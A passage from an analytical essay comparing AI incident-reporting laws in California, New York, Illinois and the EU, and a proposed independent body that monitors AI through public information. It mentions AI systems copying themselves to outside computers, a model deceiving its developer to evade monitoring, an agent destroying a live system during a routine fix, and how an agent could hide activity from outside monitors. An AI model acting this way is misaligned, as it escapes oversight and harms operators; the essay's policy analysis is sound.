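Smaller developers in California must also report incidents, but the Act's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A laboratory that trains a very powerful model before it has much revenue could therefore break the reporting rule without facing the Act's fine. Better algorithms will also let developers use less computing power than the threshold to train models as capable as those at the threshold, a problem MIRI's limits share. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the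 definitions every year from 2027, but these would take effect only if the Legislature adopted them.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline usually runs from the moment a developer becomes aware of an incident, so it limits how long the company can wait to report the incident but not how long it takes to notice it. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the Assembly's analysis describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". If a company took 54 days to discover an incident, as OpenAI may have done with the Medicare portal, the report would be due on day 69 under the wording of the law. Under the analysis's wording, it would be due on day 15, which is 39 days before the company discovered the incident.

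With a 72-hour limit, as in New York and Illinois, the report would be due on day 57, 12 days earlier than under the 15-day limit. Finding the access within a week would have made the report due 47 days earlier, even with the 15-day limit.

The EU's Code of Practice has the same limitation. Its reporting periods begin when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The company then has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. If a hospital's computers fail on Monday and the developer learns on Friday that its model caused the failure, the period starts on Friday, even though the hospital has known about the failure since Monday.

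Reporting deadlines also depend on when a developer is considered aware of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on planned amendments to New York's law, the first version of which she signed in December 2025. Under the memo, the reporting period would have begun when the developer itself determined that an incident had occurred, so a company could have delayed its report by prolonging its investigation. The final text also mentions a period of 72 hours from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses only this second starting point.

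Suppose a tool raises an alert on 1 March, staff have enough evidence to take it seriously but dismiss it, and on 22 March they accept that it was real. The report is due on 4 March if the deadline runs from when staff had the facts, but the clock doesn't start until 22 March if it runs from their determination. New York's text joins the two starting points with "or", so it is unclear which applies when they differ. The earlier one is the more sensible choice, because a company normally has the facts before it reaches a conclusion, and the clause about facts would add little if the later one applied. But the state would still have to prove what the staff knew on 1 March.

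Many dangerous events never trigger a reporting deadline. As Stix and colleagues point out, SB 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. However, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury or damage, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

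The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have been reportable in California only under the category for deception, if at all. An AI system that copied itself to outside computers and then did nothing would be a similar case. Regulators trying to prevent catastrophes need to learn of such precursors before anybody is hurt. A narrow definition keeps trivial reports from overwhelming the office, but a confirmed escape from a company's computers is serious enough to report even if it has done no damage.

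The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal from July 2026, comes closer to this. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, three of its four categories of incident require no harm, and developers would have 72 hours to report instead of the 15 days in an earlier proposal. The post sums up the government's position under the bill as "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

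Deadlines that start only when a company becomes aware of an incident also give it a small incentive not to look closely. California reduces this incentive a little by requiring large developers to describe how they identify incidents, and by allowing fines for those that ignore their own frameworks. A limit on detection time would reduce it more. If a company had to search its agents' records every week and report any incident within 72 hours of finding it, the state would learn of each incident the search caught within 10 days of its occurrence. Regulators could stage incidents to test whether the searches find them.

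### The Commission's powers

On paper, the European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. Suppose that a model on the European market sometimes copies itself to outside computers. Under the AI Act, the response could run as follows:

1. The company reports an incident, or the Act's scientific panel of independent experts alerts the AI Office.
2. The Commission asks the company for documents and other information.
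3. If these are not enough, the AI Office tests the model or appoints experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
4. The Commission asks the company to reduce the risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

This combines both halves of Turchin's definition. The AI Office doesn't have to rely on the company's account of what the model can do, and the Commission can demand more than a better report. Testing may also provide some foresight, since experts can look for a dangerous ability before it harms anyone.

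A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined 600 million euros in the EU, while the maximum fine for a single violation in California is one million dollars. If hiding an incident would save a product launch worth 50 million dollars, then by Iklé's reasoning about arms control, the Californian fine alone would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. Damage to its reputation or separate fines for several violations might deter it, but both are less predictable than a fine that rises with turnover.

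The Commission's authority is tied to the European market. A company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep running it in an American data centre, and a recall does not delete copies that users have already downloaded. The Act's duties also generally don't apply to models that a company uses only internally. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, there might be no European product to withdraw.

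The procedure is also slow compared with the incidents of 2026. The Commission must hear the company's side before imposing a fine, and the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission asks for changes. If steps 2 to 4 took four weeks each, a request to withdraw the model would come after 12 weeks, by which time a danger that doubled every month would have grown almost sevenfold. These powers suit cases where a developer keeps neglecting its safeguards, but in an emergency the Commission would depend on the company to act first, which the prospect of a large fine may encourage.

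### What an Illinois auditor can see

Illinois law provides much more access to information than power over developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year who has expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary material, including the full text of documents the company has published in redacted form. A redacted passage could show, for example, that a model had failed a test. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and may limit note-taking and copying.

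The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. She must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor cannot order the company to change anything. If she finds that it has been skipping a safety test it promised to run before each release, she can put this in her report, but the attorney general decides whether to go to court. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to report a critical safety incident.

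The attorney general may know less than the auditor. The law requires the company to send the state the redacted report, and the company may keep its redactions even when the state asks for access. The redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the company must explain them as far as those concerns allow. But a company could cite cybersecurity to redact a serious weakness in its defences, and the attorney general, who could act on that finding, might never read it.

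Timing is also a problem. If the company stops running the test the day after one audit, the next auditor may not notice for a year, and the public may not find out for another month. The audit also covers only the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not the separate section on incident reporting, so the auditor would examine how the company handles incidents mainly by comparing its practice with its own framework.

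An audit is much better at finding a bad routine than a single dangerous event. Suppose a company's framework requires someone to review every serious alert within an hour, but the records show that nobody does so at weekends. An auditor can discover this, and the company can hire more staff before an AI system causes trouble at a weekend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff misjudged an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is worth routinely checking how companies handle alerts.

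The company still chooses and pays its auditor, who may want the contract renewed. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the audit industry remains independent of AI developers. Embedded evaluators could notice a skipped test the same day, but under current pledges they would be there only if the company invited them, whereas Illinois makes the audit a legal duty.

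### In force and in use

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the state's amended law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to BillTrack50, it carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers will have to help pay for running the system. Illinois' law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

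California's first year is hard to judge from outside because reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. New York's reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had missed or hidden incidents, or that the incidents had injured nobody and fell outside the definition.

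The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The first few months will therefore provide little evidence of how willing the Commission is to use its strongest powers, and a long investigation might be under way without having produced a decision.

Judging the voluntary commitments requires a different kind of evidence. A pledge to admit evaluators starts to work as monitoring when outsiders can open the company's records without requesting each one. It also matters whether evaluators may publish unfavorable findings, and whether the company can then dismiss them. For the accord, the equivalent evidence would be an auditor's report and a change the board made because of it. The test of the channel between Washington and Beijing will be whether one government tells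 the other about an embarrassing accident.

These arrangements may also change before they have been in use for long. A New York State Senate bill of May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act. A federal law could replace parts of the state laws, and California's law, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it. California may let developers meet its reporting duty by following an equally strict federal rule. That would spare companies duplicate work, but the state might not get its own copy of each report.

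### A monitoring body without regulatory power

Because the laws leave so much unseen, some researchers want an independent body that would monitor AI without regulating it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) proposes one that would rely mainly on open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. The paper draws on earlier research and 14 interviews with specialists in AI, security and investigation. The body would look for signs that AI agents were exceeding their authority and warn governments, researchers and the public. It would not manage the response to an incident, because Bollinger and colleagues fear that an organisation designed to do both jobs would do neither well.

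They recommend starting with three methods. Analysts would collect conversations that users have shared publicly and look for deception or disobedience by the AI. They would search internet records for signs that an AI system was making unexpected connections or copying itself. They would also compare what a system reports to its operators with what it has done.

One of their examples is an agent that worked on a public code platform for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. This clue may not last, since someone could tell the next agent to keep human working hours. In another case, in December 2025, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Such an incident is unlikely to meet the American states' definition, but Bollinger and colleagues want the body to study small failures because they may give warning of larger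 ones.

One of their reasons for keeping regulation out of the body's remit is that the body could start sooner, because it would need neither a treaty nor a new law. Illinois, by comparison, passed its law in 2026 and will not require an audit until 2028. They suggest funding the body with about 50 million dollars from charitable foundations for the first two to three years.

An independent body could also work where a government agency could not. No state could veto its investigations the way permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto resolutions. A national security agency would tend to watch foreign rivals, but Bollinger and colleagues expect much of the near-term danger to come from AI systems that domestic banks, ministries and companies have chosen to use. Governments might tolerate a body that publishes findings more readily than one that can close a data centre, though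 a government embarrassed by the findings could still obstruct the body's work.

Fragmented rules are another reason for an international body. A developer may face one definition of an incident in the EU and another in California, while some countries have no reporting duty at all. National AI safety institutes test advanced models, but the first ones could not compel a company to cooperate or to pause a release. An international body could combine evidence from many countries without waiting for governments to agree on one set of rules. It would also depend less on companies' promises. Bollinger and colleagues report growing concern that developers are weakening their safety commitments under competitive pressure.

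Under the two-part definition, such a body would not control anything, because it could not act on what its analysts found. Its monitoring would also be incomplete. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They rate the chance of spotting unexpected connections or copying as low with public information and high with regulatory access. They consider traffic from agents to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models the most reliable signal, but much of it is visible only to network operators and those companies. An agent that runs entirely on a local computer may leave almost nothing for outsiders to see.

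The paper is also inconsistent about how the body would get better access. One chapter argues that cloud companies are unlikely to share data voluntarily and that only regulation can solve this in the long run. Another considers mandatory disclosure politically unlikely for now and recommends voluntary sharing, as banks do with fraud warnings. Both may be right over different periods, but the body would then lack its most useful evidence in its early years. A further suggestion is to study whether the records that British internet providers already have to keep for a year could reveal AI traffic. This would revive the objection to mass surveillance, even though Bollinger and colleagues want the data anonymised and aggregated.

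The best reply to the objection about control is that information can trigger powers that others hold. If the body found evidence that a company had hidden an incident, California's attorney general could seek to fine the company for failing to report it. In Europe, the same evidence could lead the Commission to demand documents or the AI Office to test the model. A cloud company could suspend an agent's account, probably much faster than either government could act. A developer could also end its own test, as OpenAI eventually did in July.

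The body could also send warnings to places that the state laws do not cover. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government and to certain state authorities, but their lists of recipients do not include foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", a broader category. An international body that learned of a break-in at an Australian agency could warn the agency directly.

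This reply is convincing for a company that repeatedly conceals small incidents, because a regulator has months to check the evidence and bring a case. It is less convincing for an AI system that is spreading by the hour, because the warning has to reach somebody who can stop the system that day and who trusts the warning enough to act. Publicly shared conversations are weak evidence for such a decision, since people can fake or exaggerate them. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network advertised as being for AI agents, where people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts.

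The body would therefore need agreements with the holders of these powers before an emergency. A cloud company might promise to suspend an account for an hour if two analysts independently confirmed that an agent was copying itself, and to restore it if the alarm proved false. That would give the body some influence over interventions without making it a regulator. It would also make false alarms damaging and give attackers a reason to plant false evidence to take a rival's service offline.

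The official route currently offers no such assurance. California, New York and Illinois all provide for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so the body could use these channels once they open. But the law requires officials to review only the reports from developers, and they may choose whether to review any others.
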